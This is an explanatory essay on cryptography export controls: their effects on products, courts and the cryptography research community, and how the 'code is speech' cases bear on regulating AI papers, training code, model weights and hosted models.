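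Diffie and Landau also think the government hurt its own case by the way it argued. Most American interception targets other countries, including friendly ones, which officials could hardly defend in public, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles instead. This law-enforcement argument gradually led them to proposals that suited the police, such as access to one suspect's key under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to collect messages broadly and secretly, so key recovery offered them little and they supported it less and less.

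Europe's cooperation weakened in 1999, when a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led interception network that targeted commercial communication channels. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying for its companies. Governments that had disagreed about encryption, from Denmark, which had no controls, to France, which had strict ones, now had a common reason to want encryption. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by GILC, an international coalition of civil-liberties groups, found that many countries had rejected key escrow and that France had dropped its own system. The European decision of June 2000 explains the further American concessions that July, but it came too late to explain Gore's announcement.

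The immediate pressure to relax the controls came from Congress. Members had introduced bills to do so since 1996, but without enough votes to override a promised veto. In 1999 one of these bills passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to a full vote when the administration announced new rules with much the same effect. By acting first, the administration avoided a law that would have bound it. Vice President Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

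Finally, the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but it was often too weak for them, partly because of the export rules. The government could either keep paying for custom-made products, which had become too expensive, or let manufacturers sell strong encryption everywhere.

### Counting foreign products

Both sides argued about whether foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, commissioned a survey. Walker, whose company took part, told Congress that the researchers searched product literature, reference guides and the trade press, and posted requests for information on the internet. At least two people checked each product's literature when it was available, and they phoned manufacturers to clear up technical questions. They left out fax and voice encryption. By October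 they had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, of which 123 used DES. Britain accounted for 86.

Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, kept the survey going until December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) then updated the foreign part, mostly through web searches. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the survey years after decontrol, with help from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter.

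| Date of count | Where the count appears | Foreign products | US products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | Walker | 264 from 21 countries | 288 | 552 |
| March 1996 | National Research Council | Not given | Not given | 1,181 |
| December 1997 | Hoffman and colleagues | 656 from 29 countries | 963 | 1,619 |
| May 1999 | Hoffman and colleagues | 805 from 35 countries | Not recounted | Not given |
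| February 2016 | Schneier and colleagues | 546 | 304 | 865, including 15 of unknown origin |

Later accounts often mix up these numbers. Some quote only the foreign products and others the total, so the 1993 survey can appear as 264 products or 552. Johnson's NSA history gives 1,952 products in 33 countries. That product count matches none of the totals above, though the 1993 survey did find companies making or distributing products in at least 33 countries.

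The counts are lower bounds, since the researchers could list only the products they found. The counts also measure growth poorly, because the survey team of the 1990s kept adding to one database and Hoffman and colleagues updated only some of the older entries. A few of their 805 products may therefore no longer have been on sale. The lower foreign count in 2016 does not mean that encryption had become scarcer. Schneier and colleagues found very few of the 1999 products still on the market, and they suggest that fewer products were needed once people anywhere could download the same ones.

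The surveys show that foreigners could buy DES, and later stronger ciphers, without going to an American company. By 1999 at least 167 foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES. The surveys can't show whether export controls reduced availability, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. Schneier and colleagues nevertheless credit the 1999 survey with showing that the controls did not reduce availability.

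A foreign encryption product could exist without being good or widely used. The National Research Council reviewed brochures for some foreign products and found elementary mistakes. One British program accepted a single-character key. The council had no reason to think comparable American security products were better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be about equal. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the Commerce Department as calling American encryption superior on the whole, based on a classified review of 28 products. Officials blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in public copies of the review, so outsiders could not check it.

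The kind of product mattered more than these differences in quality. Most foreign products were separate security programs that users had to find and install. In 1996 a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. Most people encrypt only when a program they already use does it for them, and American companies dominated the market for general-purpose software.

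### Whether the controls worked

Kehl and colleagues see little evidence that the export controls achieved their goals. James Lewis, a technology-policy analyst writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts encryption among the American export controls that hurt domestic industry without holding back opponents. By contrast, Diffie and Landau write that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". Their opinion carries some weight because they opposed the controls and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

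The evidence that strong encryption spread slowly is stronger than the evidence that the controls slowed it. For much of those forty years hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, as Inman had found when the NSA's fears about published research failed to come true. The National Research Council points out that few people encrypted even in the United States, where it was legal. This is imperfect evidence that lack of interest mattered more than the law, because the export rules had weakened American products too. The council thought the controls and the lack of interest had probably both contributed, which seems the most that the evidence supports.

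Whether the controls succeeded also depends on their purpose. Senior intelligence officials told the council that they expected to lose ground in the long run and wanted to delay that loss. By that standard, the eventual spread of strong encryption does not prove that the controls failed. The controls kept strong American products off foreign markets, and the council judged that this had a real effect on how many people used encryption, because foreign companies had not filled the gap.

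The length of the delay depended on the customer. The major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls barely affected them. A foreign company willing to search could buy DES from a non-American supplier by 1993 at the latest, while American companies could not export it freely until 1998, 21 years after it became a standard. People who relied on whatever came with their software waited longest. Netscape was selling a 128-bit browser to Americans by early 1996, but most foreigners had to wait for the rules of 2000. Some found a way round sooner, such as a program from Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, that encrypted the traffic from a 40-bit export browser with a 128-bit key. The controls therefore worked best against ordinary businesses and individuals, and perhaps against smaller governments that bought their equipment, and worst against the states that the NSA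 had most reason to watch.

Nobody measured the commercial cost of the export controls well. Industry groups estimated that billions of dollars a year in revenue were at risk, while one survey found known losses of only $160 million in 1993. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was confident only that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, which was not an estimate of what companies lost. Lost sales are hard to identify because a customer may reject a product for several reasons or never approach an American company.

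The losses could spread beyond encryption. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The committee also found that the campaign for key recovery had damaged trust in American products generally, because foreign competitors and some governments told customers that these products all contained a back door.

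Lewis argues that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, and that the Americans then came to dominate internet software. The first half of that claim seems too broad. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American companies still led the world software market. One of the study's sponsors had an interest in that finding, but the National Research Council also found that foreign companies had not yet filled the gap. The quick recovery Lewis describes also suggests that most of the damage was temporary. American companies lost some markets, such as internet banking in Europe, but they kept the lead in general-purpose software that had made the export controls effective.

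## Source code, free speech and the courts

Under the export rules, a programmer could commit a crime by publishing encryption code on the internet. In the 1990s several programmers and academics argued that this violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Their lawsuits gave rise to the slogan "code is speech", which campaigners now apply to AI models, but the courts' rulings were narrower than the slogan.

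### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is a ban on speech before it occurs, such as an order not to print an article or a rule that authors need a licence to publish. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, and rarely allow them. A censor who acts in advance can hide abuses of power, and authors who need the censor's approval begin to censor themselves.

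*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous AI models, distinguishes two kinds of prior restraint. If the government forbids particular speech outright, it must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A licensing system has an easier test, which comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the courts must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. Pierce argued in 1984 that the arms-export rules failed this test because they did not require court review. He also doubted that Congress had authorised officials to use the rules against publications, which weakened the argument from national security.

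The government's boldest claim to control private ideas was the born-secret rule in the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear weapons designs even if the person who works them out has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. While the magazine was appealing, someone else's account of the bomb appeared in print, and the government dropped the case.

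Diffie and Landau think the government gave up because it was virtually certain to lose. That is too confident, since the one judge who ruled had sided with the government, though only on a preliminary basis. No court has issued a final ruling on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

### PGP on disk and in print

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program. It combined public-key methods with a conventional cipher and used far longer keys than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann, but the government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

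Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. A foreign buyer could scan the pages and have a working program. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that this had something to do with the end of the investigation, but the only evidence is that the timing fits.

The Commerce Department wrote this odd distinction into its rules when it took over licensing at the end of 1996. Printed source code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. Officials also reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

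### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Karn, an engineer, had already tested the distinction between print and disk. The State Department told him he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back, but when he asked about a disk containing the same code, the department classified it as a munition. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, but upheld the rules because they targeted what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. After the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls, an appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the speech question.

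Daniel Bernstein had more success, at least for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that filled fewer than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Snuffle showed how to turn any such function into a cipher, and Bernstein wrote it partly to demonstrate that the rules were absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his academic paper about it, and instructions in English. It exempted the paper only after he sued in 1995.

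A district judge ruled for Bernstein three times, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) relied on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write and read source code, which another program must translate into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. The export rules failed the *Freedman* test because, although officials had 90 days to decide, they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court.

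Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, called encryption source code a building tool. He accepted that academics sometimes use it to discuss ideas, but thought nearly everyone else uses it to encrypt messages. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code because the court had no evidence about its expressive uses.

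The appeals court withdrew her opinion less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the district judge. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. According to his own website, cr.yp.to, the government backed away from them at a hearing in 2002. The judge dismissed the case the following year without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional, though accounts differ on the exact legal ground. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, attributes the outcome to a government strategy of softening rules that courts were about to strike down and promising not to prosecute people who technically broke them.

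Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but not electronically if the file contained the controlled code. A district judge ruled that such code was not protected speech. An appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

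Junger's victory was limited too. Martin wrote that the government may restrict code because of what it does, if it shows that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. He added that national security can outweigh free speech. The court did not apply this test to the export rules. It told the district judge to reconsider the case under the new rules.

### What remains good law

The appeals court ruling in *Bernstein* isn't binding on any court, although judges still cite its reasoning. *Junger* binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but a court there could agree that code is speech and still uphold a restriction.

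In 2001 another appeals court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges presumed that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer is communicating with another, but they upheld the ban on posting the program because the ban applied to its ability to unlock a disc.

The newest appeals ruling protects programmers less. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents without a gun manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), decided in February, Judge Krause rejected the idea that all code is speech. She also rejected Martin's analogy, because playing a score is always expressive and running a program often isn't. Under the ruling, courts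 have to ask what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use it and for what purpose. Purely functional code gets no First Amendment protection. The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed, even after a lower court gave it another chance. It has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey filed its reply on November 25, 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and in early December the justices had not yet decided whether to hear the case.

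These protections come from American law. In France, a 1990 law required the prime minister's permission to supply, export or even use encryption that kept messages secret.

### Research papers and training code

The First Amendment argument is strongest for AI research papers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less fully. A law that classified AI findings would therefore have to pass the strictest test, and the government would need to persuade a court that publishing a training method threatens direct and immediate harm. That would be hard, because someone who knew the method would still have to build a dangerous model. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. The Act shows that Congress can pass such a law, but *The Progressive* left open whether the courts would uphold one.

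Training code is the closest match to the cryptography cases, because engineers write it in ordinary programming languages and other engineers read it. A researcher who publishes a short program to explain a new technique is in much the same position as Bernstein. A company that sends its full training system to a foreign partner has a weaker free speech claim, since the partner mostly wants to run it.

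### Whether model weights are speech

Supporters of protection can point out that publishing weights is part of how AI researchers communicate. Other scientists download the weights to check results, look for flaws and study how the model works, much as cryptographers compile published code to test a cipher. Weights are hard for people to read, but so is object code, which the *Corley* judges were willing to treat as speech. Lawfare reports that a group of civil-society organisations and academics warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The purpose of a restriction also matters, because a government that bans a language model for the text it might produce is arguably regulating content. Another Lawfare article argues that laws restricting language models regulate "pure speech" and should face the most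 demanding review. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls in court, adds that people need access to such tools to speak freely.

The opposing case starts from the fact that nobody writes a model's weights. The training process sets them, whereas a programmer chose every line of Snuffle to convey a method. A reader also can't learn an idea by looking through billions of numbers. Most people who download weights want a working model, just as most people who downloaded encryption software wanted private messages. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Krause's opinion supports this conclusion because it denies protection to code that only performs a function. She likened such code to aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products even though they convey information.

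The Bernstein appeals court left open, for lack of evidence, whether object code is speech, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the court rejected the idea. A researcher who could show how scientists learn from published weights might therefore win a free speech claim that a company releasing a product would lose.

The case against treating weights in general as protected speech looks stronger, but the answer may matter less than either side assumes. Even if weights are speech, the government can probably restrict them under the *Junger* test by proving a real danger that the restriction would reduce. It can restrict them without meeting that test if they are not speech.

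### Hosted models and their answers

Someone who uses a hosted model receives neither its code nor its weights, so the government may lack the legal power to restrict access, even if doing so wouldn't violate free speech. The rules on deemed exports require a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that answering a foreigner's question probably does not release the model's technology. The rules don't cover giving a foreigner object code inside the United States. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. But the rules exempt object code even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

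Mark and Scher think Congress could pass a new law requiring government approval before a company releases a model or offers access to it, provided that the procedure is fair enough to pass a test like *Freedman*'s. The encryption rules failed because they lacked deadlines and court review, both of which Congress could include in a new law.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as the work of a person using a tool, without giving the model any rights of its own. Some answers may still be illegal to export. Just Security points out that export law covers information needed to design or produce weapons, whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. This raises the same constitutional problem that the Justice Department found in the arms-export rules in 1978. Protection would probably also depend on the type of answer. A general explanation of how a disease spreads resembles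 a textbook, while a finished program for breaking into a network is closer to the functional code that Krause left unprotected.

The First Amendment limits only the government, so it does not apply when a company, without official pressure, keeps its weights private or trains its model to refuse dangerous questions.

### Court rulings on AI restrictions

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether the government may restrict an AI model because of what it can do. The nearest ruling is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barring defence contractors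 from doing business with it. In August the court ruled that this was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. The government had not tried to stop Anthropic from releasing a model. A narrower case about the same dispute was still pending in Washington in late August, according to Fortune (2026).

A more direct test began on June 23, when Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over a Commerce Department order that had led Anthropic to shut off two models. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and that the models fall under an exemption for "informational materials" in sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But by the start of July the government had reversed its ban on one of the models, Fable 5 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*,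 2026). That may leave the judge with little to decide, as the new encryption rules did in Bernstein's case.

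## Effects on the number and location of cryptographers

Daniel Bernstein fought the export rules in court and went on to a long career in cryptography. A student who avoided the subject because of those rules would have had nothing to sue about, so the lawsuits are weak evidence of how many people the controls kept out. An estimate should start with the size of the field. In 1982 Wallerstein put it at a few dozen researchers, who together published fewer than 100 papers a year.

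### Growth after 1982

There is no census of cryptographers, and conference papers are probably the best substitute. The field's main scientific society, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), began at a conference in Santa Barbara, California, in 1982. So many cryptography meetings had taken place in a short time that people wanted someone to coordinate them, according to the historian David Kahn's report in *Accounts of IACR Formation*. Of the seven members of the planning committee, four worked for companies, one of them British, and another worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Only one, David Chaum, gave a university address.

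IACR's *List of Publications* has 40 papers for 1981, all from the first Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. The later rows of this table come from IACR's lists for its own conferences in 1985, 1990 and 2000, and for Australian conferences in 1990.

| Year | Main conferences | Papers | Presented outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Crypto | 40 | 0 |
| 1985 | Crypto, Eurocrypt | 76 | 32 |
| 1990 | Crypto, Eurocrypt, Auscrypt | 134 | 87 |
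| 2000 | Crypto, Eurocrypt, Asiacrypt | 122 | 88 |

Export licensing and the NSA's voluntary review of papers did not stop the field from growing. Both were operating for most of the years between 1981 and 1990, when the number of papers more than tripled.

Each conference accepted about 40 papers in all four years, so the totals mostly reflect the number of conferences, and the apparent decline by 2000 is misleading. By 2000 researchers with good papers were competing for places, and IACR (2000) reports that Asiacrypt accepted only 45 of 139 submissions. Researchers had also started specialised meetings. Two of these, on hardware and on fast ciphers, published another 48 papers that year.

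Other measures are also imperfect. Preneel and Clark put the IACR's membership at about 1,300 in 2007, but anyone who attended one of its events became a member the following year, so the figure includes people who came only to listen. The IACR's online archive received 69 papers in 2000 and 1,971 in 2023 (IACR, *All papers in 2023*, 2023). Some of that increase comes from researchers getting used to posting their work online, but the field has clearly kept growing. Abdalla (2025), in *Crypto 2025*, told members that the conference had received and accepted record numbers of papers, and the IACR was considering how to review more than 1,500 submissions a year.

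The table's last column shows where people met, which is only a rough guide to where they worked. Still, cryptography had an international research community very early. The 1983 meeting in Udine, Italy, was the second European conference, and its organisers came from England and West Germany.

### Why growth after 2000 proves little

Most of this growth came after the United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, but internet shopping, online banking and mobile phones spread in the same years. They gave companies a reason to hire cryptographers and students a reason to enter the field, and would have done so under the old rules too. This demand also helped to end the controls, so its effect on the field is hard to separate from the effect of relaxing the rules, even in principle.

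The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation based on demand either. IACR's *Minutes of the BoD Meeting at Eurocrypt '99* (1999) record a participant's concern that attendance had not grown in recent years, although the internet boom was well under way. Students made up about 10 per cent of registrations, which the organisers considered normal. This is one remark about one series of conferences, and companies may have been hiring programmers who never went to them. But it suggests that commercial demand took a while to reach academic research, in which case some of the growth after 2000 came from demand that predated the rule change.

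The total number of cryptographers is therefore not enough to judge how controls affected the field. Controls can discourage people from entering it, draw them into secret work, or move the work abroad, and each of these effects leaves different evidence.

### Discouraging people from entering

A few people are known to have hesitated. Hellman has often recalled colleagues warning him in the early 1970s that the NSA was too far ahead to catch and would classify anything good he found. But Hellman and the authors who dropped papers at the NSA's request were already researchers, and someone who chose another subject at 22 left no record.

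The disputes also brought the field publicity. It had only a few dozen researchers at the start, so even a few students attracted by the publicity could have outnumbered those who stayed away.

The best measurement of discouragement comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office used secrecy on a much larger scale. It issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in every 25 patent applications. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archives to identify about three-quarters of the orders and traced what happened to the inventions and the firms.

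Under a law of July 1940, patent examiners passed sensitive applications to a special office, where up to four agencies reviewed them. A single agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it early. Inventors could offer their inventions to the government but could not appeal a secrecy order. At the end of the war, the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, effective November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions, which Gross left out of his main analysis.

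Gross first looked at whether firms kept patenting in a field after receiving secrecy orders there. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because a firm can receive an order only when it is busy filing patents. So he took firms that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one order in it, and compared those that had most of their wartime applications made secret with those that had few. The table gives his estimates of how much less likely a firm was to patent in the field if all its wartime applications there had been made secret than if almost none had, after allowing for its patenting record in the early 1930s.

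| Firms | 1946–1950 | 1951–1955 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Without a wartime government research contract | 40 points | 38 points | 26 points |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 67 points | 65 points | 40 points |
| With a wartime government research contract | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

These effects, measured in percentage points, are large, and they lasted for 15 years after most of the orders had ended. Some firms stopped patenting in every field. Firms with a government contract could still sell a secret invention to the government, but small firms without a contract could only wait.

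A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing in secret. Gross thinks research itself fell, because large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets and their patenting should have changed more than small firms' if firms had only switched to secrecy. This inference is reasonable, but patent records alone can't confirm it.

Gross next used citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on the secret inventions. Secret inventions were already more important than average, so he could not just compare them with ordinary ones. He instead used differences in how long they stayed secret. Because all the orders ended together, an invention filed in 1940 stayed secret for years, and one filed in 1945 for only months. He compared each with other patents of the same type and year. As a further check, he looked at applications that officials had considered for secrecy and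 then decided not to keep secret.

Gross found no clear effect across all firms together. Among firms without government contracts, after those comparisons, a secret patent from 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely than one from 1940 to receive any later citation. The applications that officials let through showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up work without causing the idea to be permanently forgotten. Gross again found no clear effect among government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners.

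The evidence on commercial use is thinner because it comes from one company. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Other companies may have sold substitutes in the meantime, so the public may have lost less than Du Pont did.

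### Evidence that wartime secrecy worked

The same study contains some of the best evidence that compulsory secrecy can keep inventions secret. Gross followed 1,143 new technical words from wartime patent titles through the text of other patents and the millions of books Google has scanned. Words from secret patents appeared no more often than words from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed higher. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples.

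Secrecy orders can't explain the whole effect, since the government was also classifying its own research and censoring in other ways. The test also covers only printed text, and the Soviet Union learned a great deal about the atomic bomb from spies while the word "fission" was still scarce in books. Still, Gross shows that thousands of inventors and companies kept quiet for up to five years, which is more than the NSA achieved with cryptographers in the 1970s.

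Officials imposed secrecy on 45 per cent of the cryptography applications filed from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, and on 71 per cent in the peak year. Only nuclear reactions had a higher share. Two wartime cryptography applications stayed secret until 2000.

Even so, the wartime results are an imperfect guide to what happened after 1975. Gross gives no separate estimate of the effects on cryptography, and his results describe firms, which can move money between products more easily than a mathematician can change subject. Most wartime inventors also wanted to help win the war and knew that it would end. The academics of the 1970s had joined no such effort, and they earned their reputations by publishing. Secrecy orders did not stop them from publishing unless they also applied for a patent. The fields with the most wartime secrecy still grew quickly after the war, though Gross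 can't say whether they would have grown faster without the secrecy.

His results apply better to small companies with a product to sell, like the Seattle engineers with their voice scrambler. The NSA never tried to issue thousands of secrecy orders, but if it had, firms like theirs would probably have left the field.

### The NSA's grants

The NSA also came to fund research. In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the director of the National Science Foundation, visited the agency and suggested that it sponsor a small programme of unclassified research. He wanted to increase total funding for cryptography and to agree on which agency would pay for what. According to Wallerstein, the planned meetings never took place, but the NSA later set up its own programme and made its first award in the 1982 financial year. By the time Wallerstein wrote, the two agencies had jointly funded one project.

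The grants gave the NSA a friendly way to meet mathematicians, learn what they were working on and interest them in its problems. The programme was openly unclassified, which addressed much of Adleman's earlier fear that the agency would classify whatever it funded. Accepting a grant did not by itself take anyone out of public research, and young mathematicians whom the NSA paid to publish added to the number of open researchers.

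The number of grant holders who later worked for the agency is not public, so it is plausible but unproven that the programme was a recruiting tool. The same problem affects all the counts above, because cryptographers who left a university for the NSA usually stopped publishing and cannot be told apart in the conference lists from those who gave up the subject. The open field may have lost people to secret work in every one of those years, even as its output rose.

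An order on classified information that President Reagan signed in April 1982 gave researchers on public grants a small push in the same direction. As Wallerstein reads it, the order left grant holders to make the first judgment about whether their own results were sensitive. A researcher with no security clearance was poorly placed to judge that, so the safest course was to ask the NSA or work on something else.

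### Work that went abroad

Export licensing had a more visible effect on where people wrote encryption software. In 1995 two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, began releasing SSLeay, a free program for encrypting web traffic with Netscape's method. They were outside the United States, so they could offer users worldwide the full-strength encryption that Netscape could not yet export.

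In early 1999, RSA Data Security, a California company, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired Young and Hudson to develop encryption products for customers it could not easily supply from the United States. American rules also restricted technical help to foreign encryption developers, so the company needed people who already knew how to do the work. Other volunteers took over their free program and renamed it OpenSSL, and it became one of the most widely used pieces of encryption software in the world.

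American export rules also led OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, to keep Americans out of its cryptographic work. Its founder, Theo de Raadt, ran the project from Calgary, and Canadian law let him distribute free encryption software worldwide. Code from the United States might have been subject to the American rules, so the project's website asked for help from cryptographers who were not American. Americans could still work on the rest of the system.

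No American cryptographer emigrated in either case. The work moved abroad, where Young, Hudson and de Raadt already lived. A government counting its own experts might not have noticed any loss, even as foreigners gained experience building widely used software.

People often cite the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) as another example. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a replacement for DES, an American design. Ten of the fifteen accepted candidates came from teams based mainly outside the United States, and in October 2000 the government chose Rijndael, by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

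This is only weak evidence that American controls drove talent away, though. Daemen and Rijmen had trained at the university in Leuven, which had its own school of cryptography, and nothing suggests that they would otherwise have worked in America. Australia's candidate descended from LOKI, a cipher that its designers had presented in Sydney in 1990. Other countries had built up their own expertise, as one would expect once the basic ideas were in print. American controls may have helped foreign companies by keeping American competitors out, but foreign universities didn't need that protection.

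Through most of the 1990s, France had stricter rules on using encryption than the United States did, yet a team of French researchers also entered the AES competition. This suggests that controls on products do not necessarily shrink the supply of researchers. Restricting what people could buy or use seems to have affected research much less than the market.

### Australia's controls on sharing research

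Australia later applied export controls to researchers. Its Defence Trade Controls Act of 2012 covered "intangible" supply, such as emailing controlled technology to someone overseas, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. The control list included most encryption with keys longer than 56 bits. That was a high threshold in the 1970s, but practically every cipher worth studying now exceeds it.

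Cryptographers objected that the law could make ordinary teaching and collaboration a crime. A researcher in Melbourne who sent unfinished code to a co-author in Germany might need a permit, and the exemption for basic scientific research was too vague to rely on when a mistake could lead to prison. In 2015 members of the IACR petitioned the Australian government for clear exemptions for research and education. Parliament amended the law that year, before the criminal penalties took effect in 2016. Researchers could then publish civilian encryption work without a permit unless the defence minister specifically prohibited it, but sending the same work privately to a foreign colleague before publication could still require one.

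This is nearly the reverse of the American position in the 1970s, when the NSA worried about publication and paid little attention to letters between colleagues. The burden now falls on the early stage of a project, when researchers are exchanging ideas and don't yet know what they have found. A large university can hire someone to handle permits, but a doctoral student with a collaborator abroad may just choose an easier topic.

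In 2024 Australia went further and made it an offence to share controlled technology with some foreign nationals inside the country, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The new law exempted fundamental research and citizens of listed friendly countries, and removed most permit requirements for exchanges with Britain and the United States. Australian cryptographers can therefore work more freely with Americans than before, but whether they can share controlled technology with a colleague in Australia now depends more on the colleague's nationality.

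Nobody seems to have measured whether Australia's law reduced the number of cryptographers there. The IACR held Asiacrypt in Brisbane in December 2018, more than two years after the criminal penalties began, so cryptographers were still willing to go there. But conference speakers present work they are about to publish, which the law mostly doesn't restrict. Any damage would be in collaborations that never started, which are as hard to count as the students who never took up cryptography in the 1970s.

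## Concentration of expertise in intelligence agencies and favoured companies

While the number of researchers working openly grew, intelligence agencies and a few companies knew things about cryptography that those researchers did not. Some of these secret advantages came from mathematical discoveries, and others came from hidden influence over what a company sold. They lasted from a few months to several decades.

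### GCHQ's public-key cryptography

In the 1960s armed forces were struggling to distribute all the secret keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked for the branch of GCHQ that protected British communications, assumed like everyone else that the problem had no solution. It seemed that a recipient had to know something an interceptor didn't, or both would be able to read the message.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a 1944 Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. The report described a scheme in which the person receiving a call would add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient would know what noise to subtract. The scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that two people could do without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption.

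One night in bed he asked himself whether this could work for ordinary encrypted messages, and within minutes he had a proof that it could. He imagined three enormous public lookup tables. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to look up an entry in the second table, and sends back the entry. The recipient then uses this entry and the secret number to find the message in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an interceptor can't work backwards. In today's terms, the secret number is the private key and the first result is the public key.

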